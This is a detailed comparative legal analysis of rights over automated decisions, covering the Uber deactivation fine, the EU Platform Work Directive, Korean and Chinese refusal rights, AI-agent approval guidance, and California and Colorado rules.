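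Uber says the fine is disproportionate because the deactivations affected few drivers. It says it deactivated 126 drivers in Europe in 2021 because of low customer ratings. If they were the only ones affected, the fine would come to about €6.5 million per driver. But that count covers only one year of the period from 2018 to 2022, and it excludes everyone whom the software suspended for suspected fraud. The regulator has not published a total, so outsiders cannot judge how widespread the practice was, which is a fair point in Uber's favour.

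Uber's argument that fraud suspensions were usually brief concerns their effect on drivers and does not show that a human took part in the decisions. A two-hour suspension on a quiet morning may not be significant, but a two-week suspension could leave a driver unable to pay the rent. A court would have to know how long the suspensions lasted and whether suspended drivers could tell when their suspensions would end.

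There is also a practical case for letting software act first. If someone has stolen a driver's account and is collecting fares with it, waiting for an employee could cost the driver and passengers money. Uber could try to defend an immediate suspension as necessary for its contract with the driver, one of the exceptions in Article 22, but it would then have to offer human intervention and a way to contest the suspension. The case for acting first is much weaker for low ratings, because they build up over many trips and an employee has time to read the reviews before Uber closes the account.

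The regulator says that software made some of the decisions to deactivate drivers permanently for low ratings, but Uber says that software made none of them. The 2023 judgment does not settle this dispute, because it concerned accusations of fraud.

Uber has appealed the fine, and no court has yet given a final ruling. Uber is also still contesting the fines of 2023 and 2024. PPC Land cites a May 2026 analysis which found that close to 40 per cent of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines announced up to then had been annulled or were under challenge. Uber could therefore end up paying much less.

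The fine does not compensate the drivers. PersonalData.io, a Swiss digital rights group that helped the French drivers request their data, is preparing a class action to seek compensation for them.

### What a human reviewer needs

Whether Article 22 applies to cases like Uber's depends largely on what counts as meaningful human involvement, because the article's other conditions exclude few such cases. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2024), the Dutch regulator that later fined Uber, noted in advice on automated decisions by public bodies that processing readily counts as profiling and that the term "decision" does little to narrow the article's scope. A company that wants to avoid the article will therefore usually argue that its staff make the decisions.

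In March 2025 the regulator began a public consultation on guidance about the authority, competence, information and time those staff need, and about their freedom to disagree with the algorithm.

PPC Land reports that under the draft, reviewers must have genuine authority to overrule the algorithm and must use it when the case calls for it. Uber's rule that two employees had to agree gave each a veto, which is more formal power than many reviewers have, but the court lacked evidence that they used it. A company that cannot name one case in which a reviewer cleared a driver will have trouble convincing a judge that its reviewers use their authority.

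A reviewer has to understand drivers' work as well as the software. Someone who checks detours needs to know that drivers avoid certain streets at rush hour and that a satellite signal can jump between parallel roads. Uber did not tell the court what its reviewers knew, so the judges could not assume that the reviewers would recognise when the software had wrongly flagged a detour.

The reviewer needs the facts behind the flag and preferably the driver's explanation. The Dutch childcare benefit officials did not have such facts. Uber's protocols sensibly required staff to look beyond the software's information, but nothing showed that staff had asked the three drivers what happened.

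A company can undermine a careful review protocol by hiring too few people to follow it. A reviewer who had to handle 240 flags in an eight-hour shift would have two minutes for each. That may be enough to confirm that a driver's account is flagged, but not to compare a route with traffic reports and read the messages between driver and passenger.

Managers can discourage reviewers from disagreeing with the software without forbidding it. If they count it as a reviewer's mistake whenever a cleared driver later commits fraud, but never when an honest driver loses their account, the reviewer's safest choice is to agree with the software. To remove this incentive, the company would have to check a sample of both clearances and deactivations.

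These five conditions depend on each other. A reviewer with full authority but only two minutes per case is unlikely to use that authority. One with plenty of time has nothing to check without access to the route data. Meeting the conditions also costs money, which reduces the savings that led the company to automate. A company could reasonably review a one-day suspension more lightly than a permanent closure, but it could not claim that a person had decided the suspension if the reviewer had no chance to change it.

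In April 2026 the regulator opened a second consultation, on how to explain automated decisions. Its draft distinguishes general from specific explanations and discusses how far trade secrets can limit them. The two sets of guidance complement each other, because a driver who receives the reasons for a decision can point a reviewer to the mistake.

### The EU Platform Work Directive

In October 2024, the EU adopted separate rules for people who work through apps. The Platform Work Directive, formally Directive (EU) 2024/2831, is best known for making it easier for them to claim employee status. Its chapter on algorithms also protects the self-employed, which matters because Uber treats many of its drivers as independent contractors.

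Under the directive, a human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or end a worker's contract or account, and any other decision that causes equivalent harm. The rule applies even when the worker has consented to automated decisions or a contract makes them necessary. Software may still flag a driver, but it may not suspend the account by itself, even briefly. Platforms therefore cannot leave urgent suspensions to software, including in the case of the stolen account. A company that wants to suspend accounts within minutes will need staff on duty at night.

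Platforms must also have enough staff to oversee their systems. These staff need the competence, training and authority to override automated decisions, and the platform may not dismiss or discipline them for doing so. At least every two years, the platform must work with workers' representatives to evaluate how its systems' decisions affect workers. If it finds a high risk of discrimination, or that decisions have violated workers' rights, it must take steps to prevent this in future, such as changing the system or no longer using it.

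A platform that suspends or closes a worker's account must give the worker written reasons no later than the day the decision takes effect. It must also name a contact person with whom the worker can discuss the facts. The worker can then ask for a review, and the platform must give a precise written answer within two weeks. If the decision violated the worker's rights, the platform must correct it within two weeks or, if that is impossible, pay adequate compensation.

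| | Article 22 and related GDPR rules | Platform Work Directive |
|---|---|---|
| May software suspend an account by itself? | Only if the effect is not significant or an exception applies | No |
| Can consent or a contract justify automation? | Yes, with safeguards | Not for suspensions, closures or similar decisions |
| Must the company explain a decision that software only supported? | Not on the Amsterdam court's reading | Yes |
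| How soon must it answer a request? | Within one month, or three in complex cases | Within two weeks for a review |

The provision in the third row closes the gap that Metikoš criticised. The driver whom Uber interviewed would have a right to reasons under the directive, whether or not the interview made it a human decision.

The directive still has two weaknesses. It does not specify how much a person must do to "take" a decision, so a platform could still have an employee approve suspensions with a click. Courts would then have to ask the same questions about that employee as they did about the team in Kraków. Workers also have no general right to keep their accounts open during the review, so a driver suspended by mistake could lose two weeks' income before receiving an answer.

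Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. If a government missed that deadline, a driver generally cannot rely on the directive against Uber, because an unimplemented directive imposes duties only on the state. National courts must still interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, and the European Commission can take a late government to court. Once the national rules apply, data protection authorities will enforce the rules on algorithms, with the same maximum fines as under the GDPR.

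### Automated recruitment

European data protection regulators plan a joint action in 2027 on automated recruitment. In such actions, national authorities each examine the same subject, by sending questionnaires to organisations or opening investigations, and then compare their findings.

Recruitment poses a problem that Uber's reviewers did not, because a person may never see most of the cases. Suppose 5,000 people apply for a job, software ranks them, and a recruiter reads the top 100 applications and hires one person. The recruiter may read those 100 carefully, with all the authority and time that the Dutch guidance recommends, but nobody has looked at the other 4,900. The software's ranking was the decision for those applicants, even though the employer can truthfully say that a human chose whom to hire.

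An employer that relies on the contract exception for such a shortlist must provide human intervention to rejected applicants who ask for it. Few are likely to ask, because a standard rejection letter doesn't show whether a recruiter or a program rejected them. A deactivated driver, by contrast, notices that the app has stopped working. Regulators can ask employers how many applications no person opened and how often a recruiter retrieved one from below the cut-off, information that applicants cannot see.

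## The right to refuse in Korea and China

Since March 2024, South Korean employers that let software alone reject job applicants have had to publish that fact and instructions for refusing the result. People in China have had a right to refuse some automated decisions since November 2021. But the Korean right does not apply in most situations where people would want it, and Chinese law does not specify what a company must do after a refusal.

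### What the Korean guidelines offered

In December 2016, Korean ministries adopted a master plan for an "intelligent information society", built on AI and related technologies. Ethics guidelines followed in 2018, with four principles: publicness, accountability, controllability and transparency. In *Seoul PACT*, named partly after the initials of these principles, Kim (2019) set out 38 guidelines under them. They are for developers, suppliers and users of AI, and an organisation with several of these roles combines the guidelines for each. Kim's worked example was the Korean government, which was preparing to use AI in its online services.

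Controllability comes closest to a right to refuse because it means keeping the technology under human control, but it is a duty for those who build, supply or use a system. A bank that buys scoring software is a user in this scheme, while the applicant it turns down may have no role.

In 2019 the Korea Communications Commission, then the broadcasting and telecoms regulator, issued principles centred on users of AI services. According to Shin & Kim's *Korean Government Announces Guidelines to Promote Ethical AI Development* (2019), a provider whose service violated a user's basic rights should explain the main reasons behind its estimate, recommendation or decision. Providers should also keep a regular channel for users' suggestions and opinions. Users could ask questions and object, but the principles did not entitle them to a different decision.

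The government's AI ethics standards of December 2020 had three basic principles and ten requirements, among them human rights, accountability, safety and transparency. Controllability no longer had its own heading. Under safety, developers were to try to let users control a system when an obvious error or harm occurred. The government said it preferred self-regulation and wanted to avoid constraining research and industrial growth.

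The National Human Rights Commission took a firmer position in May 2022, with guidelines that covered individual autonomy, self-determination and a duty to explain, as Cho reported in *Human Rights Commission Establishes AI Human Rights Guidelines*. The commission objected that people affected by AI had no guaranteed chance to give their opinion or take part when organisations introduced and used it. It recommended that the prime minister and five ministers and agency heads, including the head of the privacy regulator, change policy and law accordingly.

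The legal right had other sources besides these guidelines. The government had submitted its bill in September 2021, before the commission reported, and had modelled the provision on Article 22 of the GDPR. The law also made one decisive change to the guidelines by giving rights to anyone whose personal data a system processes, whether or not that person uses the system.

### Article 37-2, step by step

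Korea's parliament added the right to the *Personal Information Protection Act* (2011) in 2023, as Article 37-2. The article took effect in March 2024, together with detailed rules in the *Enforcement Decree of the Personal Information Protection Act* (2011).

According to the law firm Lee & Ko, writing for Chambers, a decision in Korea counts as fully automated if a system has processed personal information without human intervention and the controller has made a final decision that affects the person's rights or obligations. The Personal Information Protection Commission, Korea's privacy regulator, looks for "substantial and meaningful" human intervention, much as European regulators do.

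Article 37-2 does not cover official decisions that an authority automates under the Framework Act on Administration. That act follows the German model, allowing automation only where a statute permits it and the authority has no discretion. A Korean who received a false welfare debt from such a system would have to use the ordinary appeals against official decisions instead.

Anyone subject to an automated decision can ask for an explanation. If the decision significantly affects the person's rights or duties, the controller must give the result, the main types of personal data used, the main criteria (including how those data influenced the result), and the procedure. For other decisions, the controller may repeat the general information it already has to publish.

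People can also submit an opinion or add information about themselves. The controller must then review whether it can take this into account, and report the outcome. The decree does not expressly require a human to do the review.

People can refuse the decision only if it significantly affects their rights or duties. The regulator considers whether the decision concerns life, physical safety or fundamental rights, whether it takes away a right or makes it impossible to use, whether it imposes a duty that is hard to accept, how long the restriction lasts, and whether the person can avoid or reverse the effect. This test is narrower than the European one, which also covers non-legal effects that are similarly serious. An employer could argue that a rejected applicant had no right to the job and lost only a chance at it.

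After a valid refusal, the controller must either stop applying the decision or have a person make it again. Not applying the decision reopens a seller's account that software has closed on a shopping platform. But it leaves a job applicant whom software has rejected with neither a rejection nor a job, so only a new decision by a person would help the applicant. The wording of the decree seems to let the controller choose between the two remedies, but Lee & Ko read it as requiring the controller to involve a human if the individual asks for one.

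The controller has 30 days to act and report the result. If it has a legitimate reason, it can extend this period twice, by up to 30 days each time, for a maximum of 90 days. It must tell the person why. The decree does not require it to suspend the decision in the meantime. A seller whose income depends on the closed account could lose three months' earnings before getting an answer.

A controller may reject a person's refusal of an automated decision if it has a compelling reason. The decree gives the example of a risk of unfairly harming another person's life, body, property or other interests. Suppose a payment company's software freezes an account that seems to be collecting money from the victims of a phone scam. Lifting the freeze on request could let the money disappear, so the company would have a good reason to keep the account frozen. Avoiding the cost of reviewers is a much weaker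 reason, because it does not protect anyone else from harm.

A controller that declines must give its reasons in writing and offer a way to object. The person can also take the dispute to a mediation committee, which normally has 60 days to propose a settlement. A party that does not reject the proposal within 15 days counts as having accepted it, and an accepted proposal has the same force as a settlement in court. The committee can hear many similar complaints together, which would suit a case where one faulty rule has harmed thousands of people.

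Controllers must also publish the fact that they make automated decisions, the purpose, the groups of people affected, the main types of data and how they relate to the decision, and the procedure for refusing. This procedure may not be harder to use than the one the company used to collect the data. These requirements are much more specific than Australia's new disclosure rule. The regulator adopted a detailed guide to them for companies on 26 September 2024, as recorded in Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted PIPC Guide on data subject's rights concerning automated decision making* (2024).

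### How much of the right remains

The right to refuse does not apply if the decision rests on any of three legal grounds, which Baker McKenzie's *Artificial Intelligence, Profiling and Automated Decision Making* (2025) sets out:

- The person has consented.
- A law specifically provides for the decision, or the controller cannot avoid it without breaching a legal obligation.
- The decision is necessary to perform a contract with the person, or to take steps towards one at the person's request.

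The GDPR has similar exceptions, but it still requires a company that relies on consent or a contract to offer human intervention. In Korea, a person has no right to demand human intervention when the company relies on either of those grounds.

#### An AI job interview

Suppose 2,000 people apply to a Korean company. Each answers questions on video, software scores the recordings, and the company automatically rejects the 1,500 with the lowest scores. A panel interviews the other 500. In a 2023 report by the Human Resources Development Service of Korea, 62 per cent of companies with at least 1,000 employees used AI in recruitment, and 20 per cent relied on it alone to screen documents.

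The regulator would treat each of the 1,500 rejections as fully automated, even though people choose from the remaining 500 applicants. But the article refers to a completely automated *system*, so the employer could argue that it doesn't cover a hiring process that ends with a panel. A court might accept that argument, which would leave the 1,500 rejected applicants without any rights under the article.

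Even if the applicants win on this point and show a significant effect, they will probably fail on the exception. They would normally have agreed to have their videos analysed before the interview. If they had not, the employer could argue that the analysis was a step towards a contract and that the applicants had requested it by applying.

The regulator has narrowed the exception a little. It interprets consent or a contract as ruling out a refusal only if the company had clearly told the person that an automated decision would follow. An applicant who agreed to a vague clause about "efficient recruitment" might still be able to refuse. But even when the clause is clear, the choice is not free, because an applicant who rejects it will usually have to give up the job. Many would not notice the clause anyway, since 62.2 per cent of the public said in an official survey that they did not read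 consent notices in detail.

The 1,500 applicants still have the right to an explanation and a review. One of them might learn that the software lowered scores for long pauses, and reply that a stammer caused the pauses. The employer would have to consider and answer the reply, but would not have to have a recruiter watch the video.

The right to refuse is most useful against companies that have neither asked for a person's consent nor made a contract with them. For example, an employer might collect public profiles from the internet, relying on its legitimate interests, and let software decide whom to exclude from a recruitment drive. Someone excluded this way could refuse the decision if it was significant enough. However, people who have never dealt with the company are the least likely to find out about the decision.

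#### A loan

A bank customer who applies for a loan would face the same obstacle, because a credit check is a normal step towards the contract the customer has asked for. But Korea had already regulated automated credit assessment in 2020, in Article 36-2 of the Credit Information Act. For credit assessments, that special law takes precedence over the Personal Information Protection Act, which under its Article 6 applies except where another statute provides otherwise.

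Under that article, applicants can ask for the result, the main criteria and an outline of the underlying information. They can submit information in their favour, have mistakes corrected or deleted, and ask the company to recalculate the result. If a score is low because of a phone bill that the applicant has since paid, correcting the entry and recalculating the score may be enough, and it is quicker than a human review. The remedy does little for a self-employed applicant whose data are correct but whose income varies from month to month. The model will produce the same score, and the applicant has no right to have a loan officer look at the accounts.

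Baker McKenzie notes that a credit company may decline these requests if complying would make it hard to establish or maintain a financial transaction or other commercial relationship. That ground seems too generous, because a lender may be able to use it in many cases where a score has caused trouble.

Borrowers probably lose less under the special law than it first appears, because the contract exception would usually have prevented them from refusing under the general law too.

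| Situation in Korea | Can the person refuse the result? | What else can the person demand? |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected by an AI interview after clear notice and consent | No | Explanation and review |
| Excluded by software using public profiles, without consent or contract | Yes, if the effect is significant | Explanation and review |
| Turned down after an automated credit assessment | No | Explanation, correction and recalculation |
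| Account closed by a platform, where the contract makes this necessary | No | Explanation and review |
| Automated official decision under the Framework Act on Administration | Not under Article 37-2 | Ordinary appeals against official decisions |

### China's broader but vaguer right

Article 24 of China's Personal Information Protection Law, which took effect on 1 November 2021, sets three rules for automated decisions. Companies must make such decisions transparently and fairly, and may not use them to give customers unreasonably different prices or other terms. If they use them for marketing or to push information to people, they must also offer a version not based on personal characteristics, or an easy way to decline. When an automated decision has a major influence on a person's rights and interests, that person can demand an explanation and refuse a decision made solely by automated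 means.

The last rule has no exception for consent or contracts. A Chinese applicant who agreed to an AI interview could still refuse its result, and so could a borrower turned down for a loan by a program. The law also applies to state bodies, so in principle a person could refuse an automated official decision.

| | Korea, Article 37-2 | China, Article 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Effect required for a refusal | Significant effect on a right or duty | Major influence on rights and interests |
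| Do consent or a contract remove the right? | Yes | The article contains no such exception |
| Does it cover official decisions? | Not those automated under the Framework Act on Administration | Yes |
| What must follow a refusal? | The controller stops applying the decision or has a person make it again | Not specified |
| Deadline | 30 days, or up to 90 with reasons | None in the article |

The fourth row shows the main weakness of the Chinese rule. A bank might respond to a refusal by closing the application, since it would no longer be using the automated decision and the article doesn't require it to make another. A voluntary national standard from 2020 advises companies to provide a complaints channel and support human review of automated results. The law requires companies to give reasons when they reject a request, and it lets the person sue. A court could order a human decision,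 but an applicant would need a lot of determination to get that far over one job or loan.

China's ethical norms for new-generation AI, which a government expert committee published in September 2021, are broader still. Under the norms, people should be able to choose whether to accept an AI service, leave an interaction at any time, and stop an AI system from operating. Providers should offer simple ways to enter or leave an AI mode. The norms apply even when the AI has no significant effect on the person, so they would cover a customer who wants to stop talking to a phone company's chatbot. In December 2025 China's internet regulator proposed a binding version for AI companions, whose providers would have to offer an easy way out and end the conversation when the user asks.

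A right to leave does little once a decision has been made. A borrower who is refused a loan can close the bank's app at any time, but the refusal remains in the bank's records. The norms are also not binding, so a person who cannot find how to leave has no claim under them.

### Little evidence that people refuse

The best Korean figures concern credit, and they count requests for an explanation, not refusals. The National Assembly's research service found that between 2018 and mid-2022 people asked credit bureaus for explanations 36,224 times and looked up their scores 3,809,069 times, or about one request for every 105 lookups. Most people who check their score probably have no complaint about it, so the low rate does not prove that the right is unwanted. But credit scores are among the most familiar and consequential automated assessments, and requests about less visible ones are likely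 to be rarer.

As of January 2025, Baker McKenzie had recorded enforcement by the Korean regulator against AI developers, but cited no case about a person refusing an automated decision. In one of its best-known AI cases, the regulator fined the chatbot developer Scatter Lab 103.3 million won in 2021 over its use of people's private messages as training data.

Chinese enforcement has been more forceful, but it too has mostly dealt with matters other than the right to refuse. In July 2022 the internet regulator fined the ride-hailing company Didi 8.026 billion yuan for violations that included analysing passengers' travel intentions without clearly telling them. The case did not involve passengers trying to refuse a decision. In November 2024 the authorities began a campaign against harmful uses of algorithms, such as unfair pricing, addictive recommendations and delivery schedules that put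 pressure on couriers. It included checks on whether users could easily turn off personalised recommendations. Regulators can test that setting themselves, but to find out whether a company handles refusals properly, they need evidence from people who have used the right or the company's records of how it responded.

### Korea's ethics principles of August 2026

Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires operators of "high-impact" AI, including systems used in hiring and loan screening, to provide for human supervision. It does not add a right to refuse the result. Article 27 allows the government to issue non-binding ethics principles, and ministers adopted a set on 21 August 2026 to replace the 2020 standards.

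The document has three values (human dignity, the common good and the sustainability of humanity) and seven principles. PyTorchKR's *대한민국 정부가 공개한 '인공지능 윤리원칙'* (2026) counts 126 tasks in it: 41 for suppliers, 36 for users, and 49 for government and society. Jeong's *정부, 'AI 윤리원칙' 제정* (2026) reports that the science ministry cited growing concern over how far to entrust judgment to AI as one reason for the document. Under the principle of human-centredness, AI should support people's judgment and choices. Developers and users should define its role clearly, allow a person to step in where necessary, and guard against relying on it too much.

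The transparency principle is wider than Article 37-2 because it also covers opportunities, which matters to job applicants. The Korea Times' *Korea's AI ethics principles lack binding force, specificity* reports that people should receive information about the criteria for a decision when AI affects their rights, obligations or opportunities. An employer that followed this principle could not withhold an explanation by arguing that the applicant had lost only a chance at a job.

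It is unclear whether employers will follow it. Choi Kyoung-jin, who directs an AI policy centre at Gachon University, told The Korea Times that "there are no sanctions for not following them". An industry official expected little practical impact, saying companies already had to do these things.

The government responded to some criticism of its drafts. It added accountability as a separate principle after receiving 116 written comments on the first version, Choi (2026) reports in *과기정통부, AI 윤리원칙 6년 만에 손질*. Civil society groups also wanted procedures for people who had suffered harm, while companies wanted guidance they could apply at work, Kim (2026) reports in *정부, 'AI 윤리원칙' 초안 공개*. The ministry has promised companies case-based guidance and checklists for each sector, but people who are harmed must still rely on existing law, with all the exceptions described above. The principles could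 have some indirect influence, because later ethics guidelines in individual fields are meant to be based on them.

### Choices that users hand to AI agents

An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal its user has set, for example by searching for a flight, booking it and paying. Here the user delegates the decision, and Article 37-2 is poorly suited to that. If a user tells an agent to book a flight to Jeju for less than 100,000 won and it buys a non-refundable ticket for the wrong weekend, the user can reject the choice, but the airline has been paid and may be entitled to keep the money. A right to refuse afterwards is much less useful here than a chance to approve the purchase beforehand.

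Companies seem to have reached the same conclusion. Starting in July 2026, Kim Byoung-pil of the Korean university KAIST surveyed 15 organisations that develop or use AI agents. They generally required a person's final approval for payments, changes to personal information or access rights, and sending data outside the organisation (Choi 2026, *AI가 '알아서' 일하는 에이전틱 AI 시대*). Eight were unsure which participant was legally responsible for what, and seven were concerned about how much of a user's authority they could pass to an agent. Kim urged the privacy regulator to specify which tasks an agent may carry out without approval. The regulator planned to publish a guide by the end of 2026.

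A user who has to confirm 40 steps a day will soon stop reading them, so it makes sense to require approval only for steps that are costly or hard to undo.

In November 2026, the government-funded institute KISDI presented another draft guide, for companies that offer agents to the public. It would require them to give users information on eight subjects, which Ahn (2026) listed in *AI가 멋대로 결제해도 이용자 책임?*. They include what the agent is authorised to do, when it can act without approval, how to change its permissions or stop it, a record of what it has done, and how to object and seek redress. The guide is still under review, and a KISDI researcher said it was not ready for publication this year.

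Park Tae-woong, a member of Korea's national AI strategy committee, argued at the same event that information was not enough and that companies should not escape responsibility because a user had pressed "confirm". If an agent makes a purchase outside the user's explicit instructions, Park said, the agent's provider and the payment company should be liable first. This would give both companies a reason to build in sensible limits and spare the user from proving which of them caused the mistake. It would still leave disputes over vague instructions, since a user who asked for "a cheap flight soon" may struggle to show that the agent went beyond them. China's 2021 norms would let the user stop the agent at any time, but they do not settle who pays for purchases it has already made.

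## Opt-outs and human appeals in California and Colorado

A Korean job applicant who has agreed to an AI interview generally cannot refuse its result. California lets people object earlier. From 1 January 2027, larger businesses there must notify people before software makes an important decision about them, and must usually offer either an opt-out or an appeal to a human. As in Korea, hiring is a large exception. Colorado's new law applies from the same day and contains no opt-out, but it may help a rejected applicant more than California's rules do.

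### Which decisions California covers

The California Privacy Protection Agency, the state's privacy regulator, set out the rules in its *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026). They build on a general privacy law that protects employees and job applicants as well as customers. According to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026), a business must comply if it has annual revenue above about US$28 million, handles personal information on at least 100,000 consumers or households a year, or earns more than half its revenue from selling or sharing personal information. Government bodies are exempt, so the rules would not cover a scheme like Robodebt.

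The decision must also be "significant", meaning it provides or denies someone financial services, housing, education, work or healthcare. Work includes hiring, pay, promotion, suspension and dismissal. Advertising does not count as a significant decision.

Finally, the software must replace human decision-making, or "substantially replace" it, which happens when a business uses the output without human involvement. The regulations define that involvement by what the reviewer must do:

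- know how to interpret and use the output
- review and analyse the output and any other relevant information
- have the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis

If a reviewer meets all of these conditions, the rules do not cover the tool, and the business owes the person no notice, opt-out or appeal under them. The test resembles the European one that Uber failed, but California has put it in a binding regulation. The regulation does not specify how much time a reviewer needs, or what happens to one who disagrees with the software too often.

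A loan officer who sees only a score and a button marked "approve" would fail the test if the file contained other relevant information. The regulations exclude spreadsheets and calculators only if they do not replace human decision-making, so an employer that let a spreadsheet reject everyone below a cut-off would still be covered.

### Notice, opt-out and appeal

The business must present its notice prominently, before or when it collects the information the software will use. The notice must name the specific decision, since "to make a significant decision" is too vague. It must also explain which categories of information affect the output, what part the output and any people play in the decision, and how the business would decide about someone who opts out. It may leave out trade secrets and details that would help fraudsters.

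If a person opts out before the software starts, the business must not use it on them. If they opt out later, the business must stop within 15 business days and must tell its suppliers to stop. It cannot require an account to opt out, and it must wait at least 12 months before asking the person to opt back in. But opting out does not oblige the business to redo a decision the software has already produced, so people who skip the notice may find out about the opt-out too late.

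A business does not have to offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human. The reviewer must consider whatever the person submits, understand the software's output, and have the authority to overturn the decision. Many businesses will probably choose the appeal because it is cheaper. Suppose a lender receives 10,000 applications and its software refuses 2,000. If 5 per cent of all applicants opted out, staff would have to decide 500 cases by hand, whereas if 5 per cent of the refused applicants appealed, staff would have to review 100.

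Two further exceptions remove the opt-out without requiring an appeal. One covers hiring and admission to schools and courses, and the other covers allocating work and setting pay. The hiring exception applies only if the employer uses the software solely to assess whether applicants can do the job, and the software works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. The employer initially decides whether its software qualifies. Neither exception covers promotion, suspension or dismissal, so an employer that automates those decisions must offer an opt-out or an appeal.

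After a decision, people in California can ask how the software reached it. The business must explain in plain language the software's purpose and logic, and how the business used the output, well enough for the person to understand how the software processed their information. The CJEU required something similar of credit agencies, but in Europe a court or regulator weighs a trade secret against the person's interest, while a Californian business may leave it out of the explanation.

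### What the agency removed from its draft

The California Privacy Protection Agency published its first formal draft in November 2024 and adopted the final text in July 2025. Its *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* describes the changes between the two.

| Subject | Draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Role of the software | Replaces or "substantially facilitates" human decisions | Replaces or "substantially replaces" them |
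| Insurance, criminal justice, essential goods and services | Covered | Not covered |
| Profiling for behavioural advertising | Covered | Not covered |
| Notice after an adverse decision | Required | Not required |
| Refusing an opt-out on grounds of security, fraud prevention or safety | Possible | No longer possible |

The first change matters most because the draft would have covered many tools that support human decisions. If a recruiter reads an application alongside a machine-generated score and then rejects it, the final rules give the applicant no rights, as long as the recruiter meets the test for human involvement. Only the change in the last row strengthens people's rights.

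The agency said it wanted to simplify implementation, focus on riskier uses without any human involvement, and bring its rules closer to laws elsewhere. Business groups had asked for much the same. CalChamber (2025), the state's chamber of commerce, accused the agency of overreach and argued that the opt-out should cover only decisions without human involvement. IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, reported that technology companies, civil society groups and Governor Gavin Newsom had lobbied heavily.

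The California Privacy Protection Agency also deleted every reference to artificial intelligence. One critic feared that companies would now call their software AI and claim to be exempt. The agency replied, convincingly, that the rules cover any technology that processes personal information and replaces human decisions, whatever it is called. The rules no longer cover technology that only supports human decisions, which is a more serious gap, and the agency has left open whether it will revisit the definition.

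### Colorado's second attempt

Colorado passed a broader law, Senate Bill 24-205, in 2024 but repealed it before it took effect. The law would have required organisations that use AI to take steps against algorithmic discrimination, according to Brightmine's *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*. Lawmakers dropped parts including a duty of reasonable care, risk-management programmes and annual impact assessments, according to the compliance company GLACIS (2026).

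Its replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, became law on 14 May 2026 and mainly gives people information and ways to respond. It has no size threshold and applies to non-profits too. It covers software that "materially influences" a decision, meaning the output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome, for example by scoring or ranking people. This test is much easier to meet than California's. Even a lender whose staff often override low scores would probably have to comply, because the scores still affect who gets a loan.

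| | California | Colorado |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Businesses above any one of three thresholds | Anyone doing business in the state who uses covered software |
| Role of the software | Decides without real human involvement | Influences the outcome |
| Notice beforehand | Detailed | A general public notice is enough |
| Notice of an adverse decision | None, unless the person asks | Within 30 days |
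| Opt-out | Yes, with exceptions | No |
| Correction of data | Under the general privacy law | A specific right after an adverse decision |
| Human review | An appeal, if the business offers one in place of the opt-out | On request, "to the extent commercially reasonable" |

Colorado also covers insurance and public benefits, but it exempts fraud prevention and tools that only summarise or organise information for a person to read.

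The definition of human review is among the most demanding in these laws. The reviewer needs training, authority to override the decision, and enough information to understand the main factors behind the output. They must consider the available relevant primary evidence and may not "default to the system output". But the employer or lender has to provide this review only as far as is commercially reasonable, a term the act does not define. The attorney general must adopt rules on the review by 1 January 2027, the day the main duties begin.

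Only the attorney general can enforce these duties. The legislature set aside US$46,190 for this work in the first budget year, assuming it would take four-tenths of one full-time post. Until 2030, the attorney general must normally give an organisation 60 days to correct a violation, if it can be corrected, before taking action. Organisations that break the law knowingly or repeatedly can lose this grace period.

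### One rejected applicant under both laws

Suppose 3,000 people apply to a national retailer for an accounting job. Software scores every application, a recruiter reads the top 100, and the system rejects the other 2,900. One rejected applicant has 12 years of experience, but the software misread a date on the CV and recorded two.

In California, the case would go as follows:

1. **Application.** The retailer shows the applicant a notice that software will screen applications. It relies on the hiring exception, so the notice identifies that exception instead of offering an opt-out.
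2. **Rejection.** The retailer sends a standard letter, which need not mention the software.
3. **Explanation.** If the applicant remembers the notice and asks, the retailer must explain how the software processed the CV. The applicant may then discover the wrong figure.
4. **Correction.** The applicant can have the figure corrected under the general privacy law. Nothing in the rules on automated decisions obliges the retailer to calculate a new score.
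5. **Review.** The applicant has no right to a human review, unless the retailer has misused the exception. That would be so if the software also rated what applicants do on their personal accounts, which the regulations do not count as performance at work. The applicant could then complain to the agency.

In Colorado, the applicant would learn more without asking:

1. **Application.** A notice on the retailer's careers page is enough.
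2. **Rejection.** Within 30 days, the retailer must describe the decision and the software's role in it, and explain the applicant's rights.
3. **Explanation.** On request, the retailer must give the software's name, version and developer, and the types and sources of data it used. The act does not expressly require it to disclose the applicant's score.
4. **Correction.** The applicant can have the years of experience corrected. The score itself is not open to correction, because the act exempts opinions, predictions and scores.
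5. **Review.** The applicant can ask for a trained person to reconsider the rejection. If 5 per cent of the 2,900 did so and each review took 15 minutes, the retailer would need about 36 hours of work. A large company could hardly call that unreasonable, but it does not have to keep the job open in the meantime.

The applicant is better off in Colorado here, mainly because a person can easily spot a wrong date and the retailer has to reveal that software was involved. California does require a fuller explanation. If the recruiter had properly reviewed all 3,000 applications alongside their scores, California's rules would no longer apply, but Colorado's still would if the scores had affected the outcome.

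### California's rule on discipline and dismissal

On 30 September 2026 Newsom signed SB 947, known as the No Robo Bosses Act. From 1 July 2027 it will prohibit private and public employers in California from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee. It does not cover hiring. An earlier version also covered deactivation, according to an analysis by the Senate Committee on Labor, Public Employment and Retirement, but the duties in the final act mention only discipline and termination. It is therefore doubtful whether a driver locked out of an app could rely on them.

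When an employer relies "primarily" on a system, a human must corroborate the decision. Under the statute, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), the reviewer may consult sources such as personnel files, managers' evaluations, work product and witness interviews, but none of these is required. The reviewer may instead use the "data that was collected or used to produce" the output.

Suppose a warehouse system recommends dismissing a worker whose scanner was idle for 47 minutes. The reviewer opens the scanner log, finds 47 idle minutes, and corroborates the output. A conveyor belt had broken down, but the log does not show that. The employer may not use an output that the reviewer concludes is "inaccurate, incomplete, or misleading", but a reviewer who has seen only the log has no reason to conclude that. The act does not require anyone to ask the worker what happened. In the Uber case,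 by contrast, the Amsterdam court put great weight on whether someone had spoken to the driver.

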